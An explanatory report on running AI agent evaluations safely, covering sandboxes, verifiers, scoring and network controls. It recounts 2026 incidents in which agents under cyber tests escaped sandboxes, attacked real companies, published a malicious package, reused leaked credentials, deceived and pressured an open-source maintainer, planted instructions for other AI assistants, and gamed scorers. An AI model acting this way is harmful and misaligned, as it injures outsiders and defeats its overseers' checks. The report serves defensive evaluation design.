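# Running agent evaluations safely: protecting outside systems and final checks, and accounting for every timeout and crash

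## What is an agent evaluation made of, and what can a bad run damage?

An agent evaluation tests an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. The evaluators give the system a goal and tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database program. They let it work in a computer environment for minutes or hours, then run a check to determine whether it reached the goal. The US standards institute NIST describes these evaluations as tests of whether models can use tools "in a multi-turn feedback loop" to solve problems like debugging software. In this loop, the system issues a command, reads the result and uses it to choose the next command. Developers, users and independent evaluators use the results to track what models can do and to decide where to use them.

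In an invented example, a mail-order company keeps the records of 50,000 customers in an old database that holds each name and address in a single line of text. The agent must move the records to a new format, with separate fields for name, street, town and postcode, and then email every customer to announce the change and ask for corrections. To measure how often the agent succeeds, the evaluators plan to run the task 100 times. They first save a snapshot of the old database, a complete copy that they can restore in a minute or two. But they can't take a snapshot of the customers' inboxes or recall an email once it has been sent.

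### The parts

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a "timed exam" with five components: an instruction, an environment, a known correct solution, grading code that runs after the agent stops, and a budget of processor power, memory and time. Besides the task, an evaluation includes a sandbox, software that turns a model into an agent, and software that runs the whole test.

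| Part | What it is | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The text that sets the goal and the rules | Convert every record, send each customer one email, finish within an hour |
| Environment | The files, programs and services the agent works with | A Linux machine with the old database and a mail program |
| Sandbox | An isolated environment that limits what the agent's actions can reach | A container (a sealed-off set of files and programs) around that machine, with or without a route to the internet |
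| Reference solution | A known correct solution | A conversion and mailing script by one of the company's engineers |
| Verifier | The code, model or person that makes the final check and assigns the score | A script that compares the new database with the right answers and counts the emails |
| Resource limits | The most time, processor power, memory and disk space a trial may use | One hour, two processor cores, 4 GB of memory |
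| Agent harness | The software that gives a model its tools, prompts and memory and so makes it an agent | A program that passes the model's commands to the machine and the output back to the model |
| Evaluation runner | The software that starts trials, enforces limits, calls the verifier and records results | A program that runs the task 100 times and reports the pass rate |

The field has no settled vocabulary. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls the verifier a "grader" and the runner an "evaluation harness". The word "harness" on its own can mean the runner in *TerminalWorld* (2026), a set of command-line tasks for agents, but it means the layer around the model in *RRSI* (2026), a paper on agents that improve their own software. When NIST released draft guidance on automated testing in January 2026, with the notice *Towards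 Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked the public which terms the field should standardise.

The distinction matters because a score always depends on more than the model. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compared public results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark (a published set of test tasks) in which agents work at a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% with one agent harness and 76.4% with another.

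Evaluators run the reference solution to check the test before any agent takes it. If the engineer's script passes, the task is solvable and the verifier accepts at least one right answer. If the script fails, the fault lies in the test. A pass is no evidence that the verifier rejects wrong answers, though, and the script covers only one of the many correct ways to do the task.

The instruction has to specify everything the verifier checks. If the verifier looks for a table named "customers_new" but the instruction never mentions that name, an agent that correctly converts every record into a table named "customers_v2" fails despite following the instruction. Anthropic reports a similar case from an audit of Terminal-Bench, where tests assumed a file location that the task description left out. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a set of robot-control tasks, the instruction file therefore states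 every convention the agent cannot infer, including units and coordinate frames.

### One trial, from set-up to reset

A trial is one independent attempt by one agent at one task. Harbor is a widely used evaluation runner from the team behind Terminal-Bench. According to the *Overview* in its documentation, the runner starts the environment, the agent acts in it, the verifier inspects what the agent left behind and produces a score, and the runner then shuts the environment down.

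In the example, the runner first builds a fresh container, loads the snapshot of the old database into it and sets the memory limit. It then starts the agent harness, passes it the instruction and starts the timer. Harbor copies the reference solution into the container only when the evaluators run that solution to test the task.

The harness then sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, and the model replies with a command, such as a query for the first ten records. The harness executes the command and returns the output. After a few dozen rounds, the agent has written and run a conversion script, found 300 addresses without a postcode, repaired them and started on the emails. Almost every round has changed a file, a table or someone's inbox.

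The trial ends normally when the agent declares that it has finished. It can also end in other ways:

- The hour runs out while the agent is still sending emails. This is a timeout.
- The container never starts, or the company that serves the model has an outage. This is an infrastructure failure, a trial broken by the test equipment or a service provider.
- The agent deletes a system file that the machine needs, and the machine goes down. This is an agent-caused crash.

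The verifier runs after the agent stops. Harbor then copies the test files into the container, and the test script must write a number to a reward file there. *RRSI* says that Terminal-Bench counts a task as solved only if its tests pass after the agent has stopped, so an answer that looks plausible but fails the tests gets no credit.

The last step is the reset, in which the runner destroys the container and builds a new one from the snapshot for the next trial. This returns everything inside the container, including the database, to its starting state, but it cannot recall emails the agent has already sent. Runners also seldom run trials one at a time. In Harbor, a "job" is a collection of trials that run in parallel, so a dozen copies of the agent may be writing to customers at once.

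### Why this differs from marking written answers

A multiple-choice test compares the model's labels with an answer key, and older tests of written text use a formula to compare the text with a reference answer. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) contrast both with agent evaluations, where success means completing a whole task and the evaluator must judge an outcome such as edited files or working code. The agent's own account of its work doesn't establish success. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent that reports "all customers migrated and notified" after converting 49,000 of 50,000 records has failed.

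So the verifier grades the same container that the agent has been changing for the past hour. An agent with full control of that container can alter the database, the mail log that the verifier uses to count emails, and the programs that the verifier depends on.

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound result. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. A task fails this condition if a converted copy of the database is left in a backup folder, because the agent can copy the answer. Outcome validity means that a positive result from the verifier indicates success. A verifier that only counts rows fails this condition, because it would pass 50,000 blank rows.

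The computer that runs the model can also affect the result of an agent evaluation, though it has no bearing on the score in a written test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes agent evaluations as "end-to-end system tests". For example, the software that runs containers reserves an amount of memory for each container and kills the container at a hard limit. If the evaluators set both to the same value, a momentary spike in memory use is enough to end the trial.

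Suppose one agent loads the whole customer database at once and needs 5 GB for a few seconds, while another converts 1,000 records at a time and never uses more than 1 GB. Under the 4 GB limit, only the second agent finishes. With 8 GB, both do. The first agent's failure is a fair result if the evaluators count using little memory as part of the skill, but it is misleading if they only meant to test whether the agent can convert a database. Buchanan and colleagues therefore treat performance as the result of the model, harness and resources together.

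### Three kinds of damage

**Damage to outside systems** happens when the agent's actions reach past the sandbox. An action is irreversible if the evaluator cannot undo its effects by resetting the test environment. Even an ordinary command can be irreversible, depending on which system it affects. If the mail program delivers to a dummy server inside the container, the reset deletes the emails. But the same command emails real people if the program delivers to a real mail provider, and 100 trials that all reach the last step send five million emails. An edit to a live billing system would also be irreversible if the evaluators have no copy of the system.

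UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, classifies sandbox isolation along three axes: the tools the model may use, the host machine it must not escape to or compromise, and the network through which it might contact other systems. The emails leave through the network as egress, meaning traffic out of the sandbox. Such harm has already occurred. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as the research organisation METR reported that August.

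**Damage to the final check** means the verifier's result no longer reflects the work. An agent could write a passing score into the reward file, or add 50,000 invented lines to the mail log. Evaluators at NIST and elsewhere have found that agents sometimes use their tools to cheat. An agent can also damage the check by accident. If it upgrades a shared software library for its own script, it may break the verifier, which depends on the old version. If it fills the disk, the verifier may have no room to write its result. In both cases, correct work earns a zero. The risk is greatest where the agent and verifier use the same container. Since May 2026, Harbor (2026) has offered evaluators a separate sandbox for the verifier, which receives only the files they choose to copy across.

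**Damage to the reported score** comes from trials that never reach a normal end. Say that the 100 trials turn out as follows:

| How the trial ended | Trials |
|---|---|
| Agent finished, verifier passed the work | 60 |
| Agent finished, verifier failed the work | 25 |
| Timeout | 9 |
| Infrastructure failure (container never started) | 4 |
| Agent-caused crash | 2 |

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 trials. The evaluator could report 60% over all trials, 62.5% (60/96) after leaving out the four in which the agent never got to work, or 70.6% (60/85) after leaving out every trial that ended abnormally. The agent did the same work in each case, and only the scored denominator, the number by which the evaluator divides the successes, has changed. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which denominator the evaluator used. *TerminalWorld* therefore gives two rates, one over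 all trials and one without those that broke before the agent could begin, and counts timeouts as failures in both.

### When one fault does several kinds of damage

Suppose the evaluators open one account at a real mail provider and put its password in every container. Even if the reset works correctly and gives each trial a new container and a clean database, it doesn't restore the mail account, so any changes one trial makes to the account carry over to the next.

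The first trial sends 50,000 emails, and the provider keeps copies in the "sent" folder. The verifier checks that folder for one message per customer. In the second trial, the agent converts the database but sends no emails, and it still passes because the verifier finds the messages from the first trial. An agent could also open the folder and copy the wording of the earlier emails. Anthropic saw something similar in its own tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the git history (the log of past changes to a set of files) left by earlier trials.

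The provider also caps the account at 200,000 emails a day. Four full mailings use up the allowance and send each customer the same announcement four times. In the next trial, the provider refuses every message, the agent keeps retrying until the hour is over, and the runner records a timeout that makes the agent look slow. Every later trial that day fails the same way. The evaluators may mistake this one repeated failure for dozens of independent ones, and their score is correspondingly less informative.

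Simple fixes can prevent one kind of damage but cause another. If the evaluators cut off the network without replacing it, no customer receives an email, but a capable agent spends its hour trying to send emails that cannot leave and is counted as a failure. Automatic retries can harm customers instead. Suppose a container loses its connection after the agent has sent 30,000 emails, and the runner classifies this as an infrastructure failure and restarts the trial from the snapshot. The new attempt has no record of the first, so the agent converts the database and emails everyone. The results then show one trial and one pass, although 30,000 people have received the email twice.

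## How have agent evaluations harmed real systems?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI all disclosed that agents under test had attacked computers or people outside the test. Every case came from a cyber evaluation, which measures how well an AI system can break into computers. Most used a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the evaluators invent a company, hide secret text (the "flag") on a machine in a simulated network, and tell the agent to break in and find it.

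The agents reached the outside world in three ways. Irregular, a contractor, built tests for several developers, and those tests were connected to the internet when they should not have been. UK AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. At OpenAI, agents broke out of an isolated environment.

### Missing isolation at Irregular

Irregular is a security firm in Tel Aviv that tests unreleased models for the large AI developers, often running thousands of simulations in two or three days. The developers expected the agents to stay inside a simulated network. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its prompts described the test to Claude as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left machines in the test connected to the open internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the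 two companies and says neither knew about the open connection.

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, traces one group of cases to a fictional company whose name matched the domain of a real website. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from the company's database. Irregular's engineers had made up the name, and their checks missed the little-known website. The instructions gave the agent the addresses of its target inside the simulation, and in the vast majority of trials it stayed there. In a handful, it targeted the real website, usually after hundreds of turns. The instructions did not forbid this. According to Anthropic's longer assessment, from September 2026, none of its prompts said which systems were in scope.

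Models from several developers attacked the matching domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in this way in four trials. In the trial Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions on the simulated target without finding the flag, then searched more widely and found the company. It continued its attack until the company's server stopped responding. It also came across accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

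Another scenario mentioned a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry where most Python users get software. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name so that the fictional company's computers would install it, but the registry was the real PyPI. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, after 15 real systems had installed and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that firm's live database.

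In Anthropic's other two incidents, the agent had lost its target. In one, an unreleased research model was partway through its task when the test environment shut down the target machine, which had a 24-hour limit. The agent then scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into a company's system because it had mistaken neighbouring machines on the network for other contestants' targets.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The agent tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the trial. It also found the open route to the internet and took control of a stranger's machine. The trial took place in January 2026, making it the earliest dated case, although Anthropic only found it in August.

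The other developers have published less. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials for that site. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's statement that its model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, the NPR reporter Huo Jingnan (2026) called that statement "very brief and vague". An unnamed source told Mann that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it also changed the hacked company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

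Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini entered the protected systems of three real companies during a test in May. Google confirmed the case on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. Reports differ on how it happened. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* says all three companies shared a name with a fictional company. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes one case in which the names matched and the agent guessed a password, and two in which it found other companies' credentials in public repositories. The Hindustan Times account follows the *Journal*, which broke the story.

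| Model | What the agent did | Known harm | Who noticed | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over a third party's machine | Changed settings, read one person's private information | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four trials) | Attacked the company that shared the target's name | Copied user data, deleted an account | Anthropic, on 24 July | Anthropic |
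| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package | Ran code on 15 systems, entered one firm's database | Anthropic, on 24 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic research model | Broke into one company's system | Downloaded files, inserted a remote-control script | Anthropic, on 24 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI model | Exploited the website that matched the target | No impact found beyond the site's own data | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | OpenAI |
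| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a third-party service | Changed internal systems, according to one unnamed source | Irregular, which told its customers in late July | Mann |
| Google's Gemini | Entered three companies' systems | None, according to Google | Irregular, which told Google in late July | Xinhua |

Irregular says all the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue in a single scenario. That account fits the cases with a matching company name, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The malicious package and the two lost targets had nothing to do with a company's name.

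The developers found these cases months late, and largely because one developer's disclosure prompted another to check. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking its stored transcripts, and by 24 July it had found three incidents, though its search missed the January incident. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions either. Irregular says its logs are hard to monitor because they are full of attacks by design, so an alarm that reacts to hacking goes off in almost every trial.

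### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an experiment that compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which people or AI systems practise attacks. The experiment ran seven models on them in 122 trials. AISI left the internet open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests in released products. Agents were meant to attack only the range, but keeping attacks inside it depended on their behaviour. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but it did not explain what the agents could use the internet for.

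In 10 of the trials, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

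Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant for other people's AI coding assistants. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. When trials have internet access, later agents can access what earlier ones left online, much as the trials in the database example shared one mail account.

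On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team stopped every trial within about an hour. The unsanctioned activity had been going on since 25 July.

The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. A suspicious member of the public had opened the code in an isolated environment. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The messages to real people also could not be undone. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

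AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were persistent and looked for any route to the flag. It names four features of the test that contributed:

- **Open access.** AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not review the decision quickly enough as models improved.
- **No purpose-built live monitoring.** The alert came from general security monitoring after the fact. A system that watched the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.
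- **No stated rules for internet use.** The instructions did not forbid agents to use the internet against real people or to deceive them. AISI had not thought such rules necessary for models trained to behave as their developers intend.
- **Faulty prompts.** In a number of trials, a misconfigured prompt made it look as if the task had no solution within scope.

The faulty prompts only partly explain the agent's behavior. In some trials, it did the same thing even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

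### An escape at OpenAI

The OpenAI agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, broke out of their sandbox and then entered Hugging Face's production systems. AISI's agents never tried to break out, and the agents in Irregular's tests used a connection that was already open. According to Fortune (2026), the OpenAI agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, which investigated the case that August, thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. On either account, the agents attacked an outside company to try to get around the final check.

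METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A correct network configuration would have prevented the cases at Irregular, but this attack shows that evaluators also have to plan for an agent that attacks the isolation.

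### Why the cases give no general rate

These cases prove that an agent evaluation can harm outsiders, but they don't show how often it happens. As of July, Anthropic had found six harmful trials among 141,006 in which Claude might have had internet access, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. AISI's rate was 10 in 122, or about one in 12, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's.

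The gap is partly due to different denominators. All of AISI's agents had internet access, while Anthropic's total covers every trial in which access was possible. Estimating how often agents misuse an open connection requires counting only the trials that had one. AISI's figure is closer to that estimate, but its trials were not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, and later agents reused what it had left behind. The rate also varied by model, with nine harmful trials out of 43 for Mythos 5 and one out of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

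The conditions were unusual too. The agents had instructions to hack something, and Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all describe tests with safeguards lowered. Anthropic later ran the cyber classifiers from its released products on the transcripts of its first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. So the rates are weak evidence about an ordinary task such as migrating a customer database.

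Agents also try to cross boundaries outside hacking tests. Anthropic built simulated software and data-engineering tasks that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of trials, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never tried.

Any count of known cases is also a minimum, because detection was incomplete. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic has since searched a far larger set of transcripts and found no other case as serious, which makes its count more reliable. The other developers have not described a search on that scale.

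### Was the model or the configuration to blame?

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular says the real website lacked several common security practices and most frontier models could easily have exploited it, so nothing notable can be learned from the case about any one model's behaviour. Google did not consider its case a sign of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said that "in this case, the model acted appropriately" because Gemini stopped once it had determined that the systems were real.

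Others reject these explanations. In Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, objected that models were leaving their bounds and "doing actual cyberattacks". In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations with sandbox partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards.

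In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic said that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

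The evidence comes largely from experiments on the stored transcripts. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the package incident on its own, and they classified 79% of it as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly included that judgment for only 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the trial from just before the agent committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. It stopped trying to publish by the original route only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet.

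Opus 4.7's reasoning, by contrast, described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because the agent could reach it from the test network. In replays of the unaltered transcript, the agent acted against the company 69% of the time. A banner on the company's system forbidding access reduced this rate to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. The agent would probably have left the company alone if the evaluators had stated the scope clearly.

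An agent can become less likely to follow a rule over a long trial. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before it acted, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

These experiments have weaknesses. Many replays begin from a transcript that already contains harmful actions, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to classify the results. Anthropic is also studying its own models, although it has given METR access for an independent investigation. AISI says it cannot yet tell when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

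On the present evidence, both explanations are partly right. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked, so the configuration made the harm possible. But once an agent can reach outside systems, the likelihood of harm also depends on the model. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of trials, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The actual risk is probably lower than those percentages, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the agents correctly concluded that the environment was simulated.

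The same experiments cast doubt on Google's defence that its model stopped. Anthropic had similarly said in July that its research model ended its attack after recognising a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of cases. Gemini's three stops may be more typical of its behaviour, but three trials are too few to tell, and Gemini had already entered a real company's system each time.

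## How can evaluators keep agents away from systems that cannot be restored?

Evaluators have to decide what an agent can access before the first trial begins, because stopping after it has entered a stranger's system is too late. They can first list every outside system the agent could reach during the task, then sort its possible actions by whether a reset would undo them, and finally choose a substitute or a control for each action.

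### Listing the systems and sorting the actions

The instruction is a poor guide for making the list, because it names only the systems its writers had in mind. In the database example, it mentions a database and some emails, but the mail program also needs a mail provider, which delivers to 50,000 inboxes. An agent that finds 300 addresses without a postcode may search online for a lookup service, and an agent whose script needs a missing software library will try to download it from PyPI. If the evaluators copied the database from the company's live system, the copy may also contain working passwords for its payment service.

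Evaluators can find many of these connections by running the reference solution in a sealed sandbox and recording every connection it attempts. A few supervised trials with an agent in the same sandbox will reveal connections that the reference solution never attempts.

The next step is to sort the actions into three classes. Reading leaves the outside system unchanged. Reversible writing changes something that the evaluators can restore, such as a table inside the container. Irreversible actions include sending messages and spending money, and any action that nobody can classify with confidence should be treated as irreversible. Such actions also occur outside cyber evaluations. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that US agencies gave unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery as examples of what can go wrong.

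Some actions that look like reading can cause harm. A postcode lookup sends a customer's address to another company, which may keep it. Opening a web link can confirm an order or cancel a subscription.

| Action in the database example | Class | Substitute or control |
|---|---|---|
| Read the old records | Reading | A copy inside the sandbox, with invented names and addresses |
| Write the new tables | Reversible writing | The same copy, which the runner restores from the snapshot |
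| Look up a missing postcode | Reading, but it discloses an address | Recorded responses, or a postcode table inside the sandbox |
| Download a software library | Reading, but it brings in outside code | A local store of approved packages that accepts no uploads |
| Email the customers | Irreversible | A dummy mail server inside the sandbox |
| Use a payment password found in the database | Irreversible | Delete the password from the copy and block the network route |

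A substitute is usually better than a control because it takes the real system out of the test. With a control, the agent could still harm the real system if a filter, a limit or a person fails.

### Substitutes for a live service

A simulated service is a program that imitates the real one as far as the task requires. For example, a dummy mail server saves each message to a file instead of sending it, then reports that it was sent. In the 2024 benchmark τ-bench, agents change orders and bookings in the databases of a mock shop and a mock airline, while a language model plays the customer.

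A simulation tests agents only under the conditions its builders included. The dummy server never rejects an address or marks the announcement as spam, so the score does not measure how an agent would handle those problems.

A language model can also simulate the outside service. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests of a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks open to cheating. Another language model simulated the result of every tool call, so when the agent attacked another company's infrastructure, it affected no real system. Such simulations are quick to set up, but their invented details can contradict one another and reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

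A self-hosted copy runs real software on the evaluators' own machines. WebArena, a 2023 benchmark for agents that use a web browser, has its own working shop, discussion forum and code-hosting site. The agent sees real menus and error messages, but the sites have no live user community or new content. Copied software may also stay connected to the original services. For example, a copied shop could still send order confirmations through the real mail provider, so evaluators also need to block its connections to outside systems.

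Evaluators can record a real service's responses in advance and play them back to the agent. StableToolBench (2024) does this for a large collection of web services and uses a language model to answer requests that have no saved response. Recordings work well for lookups, such as finding a postcode, but badly when the agent writes data, because the saved responses don't reflect its changes.

A test account is an account with the real provider that evaluators use only for testing. It is the most realistic substitute because it keeps the provider's real login, error messages and limits. It is also the riskiest, since one wrong setting can send a test message to a real recipient. Evaluators should use the provider's own settings to restrict delivery to addresses they control, because the agent could change a restriction set inside the container. They should also reset the account between trials.

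The dummy server is enough for the 100 trials in the example. The task tests whether the agent writes to each customer exactly once, and the saved messages show whether it did. A test account would be worth the extra risk only if the evaluators also wanted to measure how the agent handles a real provider's refusals.

After replacing real systems with substitutes, evaluators should run the reference solution again. Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. For example, if a dummy mail server crashes after 10,000 messages, the agent could look for a real one.

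### Isolating execution and the network

Isolating the agent's code stops it from changing the machine that runs the test or interfering with other trials. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which AISI released in August 2025, is a free set of tools for this. It extends Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests, so the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the model or the password for it.

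The toolkit has three plugins for different levels of risk and complexity:

- Docker Compose runs a task across several containers on one machine and is the easiest to start with.
- Kubernetes handles larger environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes.
- Proxmox gives the agent a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, for high-risk evaluations.

Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let an agent out. A virtual machine adds another barrier. AISI also wrote a protocol to help evaluators choose a level of isolation, and helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's AI testing centre adopt the tools.

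When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly concerned about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, and it was still considering how to respond if an agent attacked Inspect from inside the sandbox. A sandbox can also reveal information to the agent inside it. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of its research history, despite initial countermeasures.

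Even perfect isolation of execution does not block a connection that evaluators left open on purpose. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that nothing escaped AISI's sandbox in the July incident.

The network therefore needs its own control. The safest default is to block all outbound traffic except to a short list of permitted destinations, known as an allowlist. The sandbox can reach the internet only through a gateway, a separate machine that checks each request against the list, refuses any that aren't allowed, and keeps a record. The rules must be outside the container because an agent with full control of the container could rewrite them.

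In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for evaluating highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices include a strict allowlist with a monitored gateway and, where possible, single-use infrastructure. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the US government's current term.) Anthropic is stricter about cyber evaluations and by default permits only a connection to the model itself.

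An allowlist controls which sites an agent can reach, but not what the agent does there. An agent allowed to download tools from a code-hosting site can also open an account and write to strangers. The gateway should therefore refuse uploads, logins and form submissions, or the evaluators should supply a local copy of the files. The gateway must also cover less obvious traffic. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol used a public tunnelling service during AISI's July evaluation to make a server inside its test environment reachable from the internet.

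An agent can also escape through the gateway itself. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a package-registry proxy, which fetches software for machines without direct internet access. Each permitted service adds software that an agent can attack, which is a good reason to permit only a few.

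### Credentials, names and limits

A credential is a password or key that gives access to a system. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends giving each agent its own credential that has narrow rights, expires soon, and can be canceled by its owner at any time. If the mailing task used a test account, a new key for each trial could allow the agent to send messages but not read the "sent" folder. The agent then could not copy messages from earlier trials, and a leaked key would be useless after the trial ended. Narrow credentials offer no protection when an agent finds someone else's password, as several did in the 2026 incidents.

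Reserved names reduce the risk that a fictional target turns out to be real. Internet standards set aside endings such as ".test", ".example" and ".invalid", under which nobody can register a public website. An agent that tries to reach "northfieldparcels.test" on the open internet will therefore find nothing. The standards also reserve blocks of numerical addresses for documentation.

These endings look artificial, and an agent may infer from them that it is in a test. Evaluators who want an ordinary-looking name can register the domain themselves and keep it for as long as anyone uses the task. Irregular proposes to recheck its fictional names before every run, since someone may register a matching domain after the first check. But reserved endings and rechecks don't prevent every mix-up. In one trial, a model moved on to a website whose name was only somewhat similar to the target's.

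Spending and rate limits restrict how much harm a mistake can do. If the mail provider caps each trial at 50 messages, an agent that tries to send 50,000 can send only 50. There should also be a cap across all trials, because a hundred trials with 50 messages each can still send 5,000. A limit can't stop the first harmful message, and it must be high enough for a correct solution to finish.

### Approval, monitoring and stopping

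When an agent requests an action that cannot be undone, the gateway holds the request until a person approves or refuses it. The reviewer should see the actual recipients and text, because the agent's summary of the request may be wrong or deceptive.

Human approval works when there are only a few important actions to review. A reviewer who has to click through hundreds of requests will soon stop reading them. For a mailing of 50,000 emails, it makes more sense to approve the text and the recipient list once and have the gateway refuse anything that differs. Waiting for a reviewer also counts against the agent's time limit unless the runner pauses the clock.

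Live monitoring is meant to catch actions that the other controls miss. Anthropic recommends a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic and is given the scope of the exercise. If the agent goes out of scope, the monitor should end the trial and alert a person. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its own evaluations that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and blocks the action before the command runs. Previously, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

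Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour by unreleased models within 30 minutes. That would be much faster than earlier detection, which took days or months. But the malicious package in Anthropic's PyPI incident reached 15 systems in less than an hour, so an alert within 30 minutes could still come after the harm.

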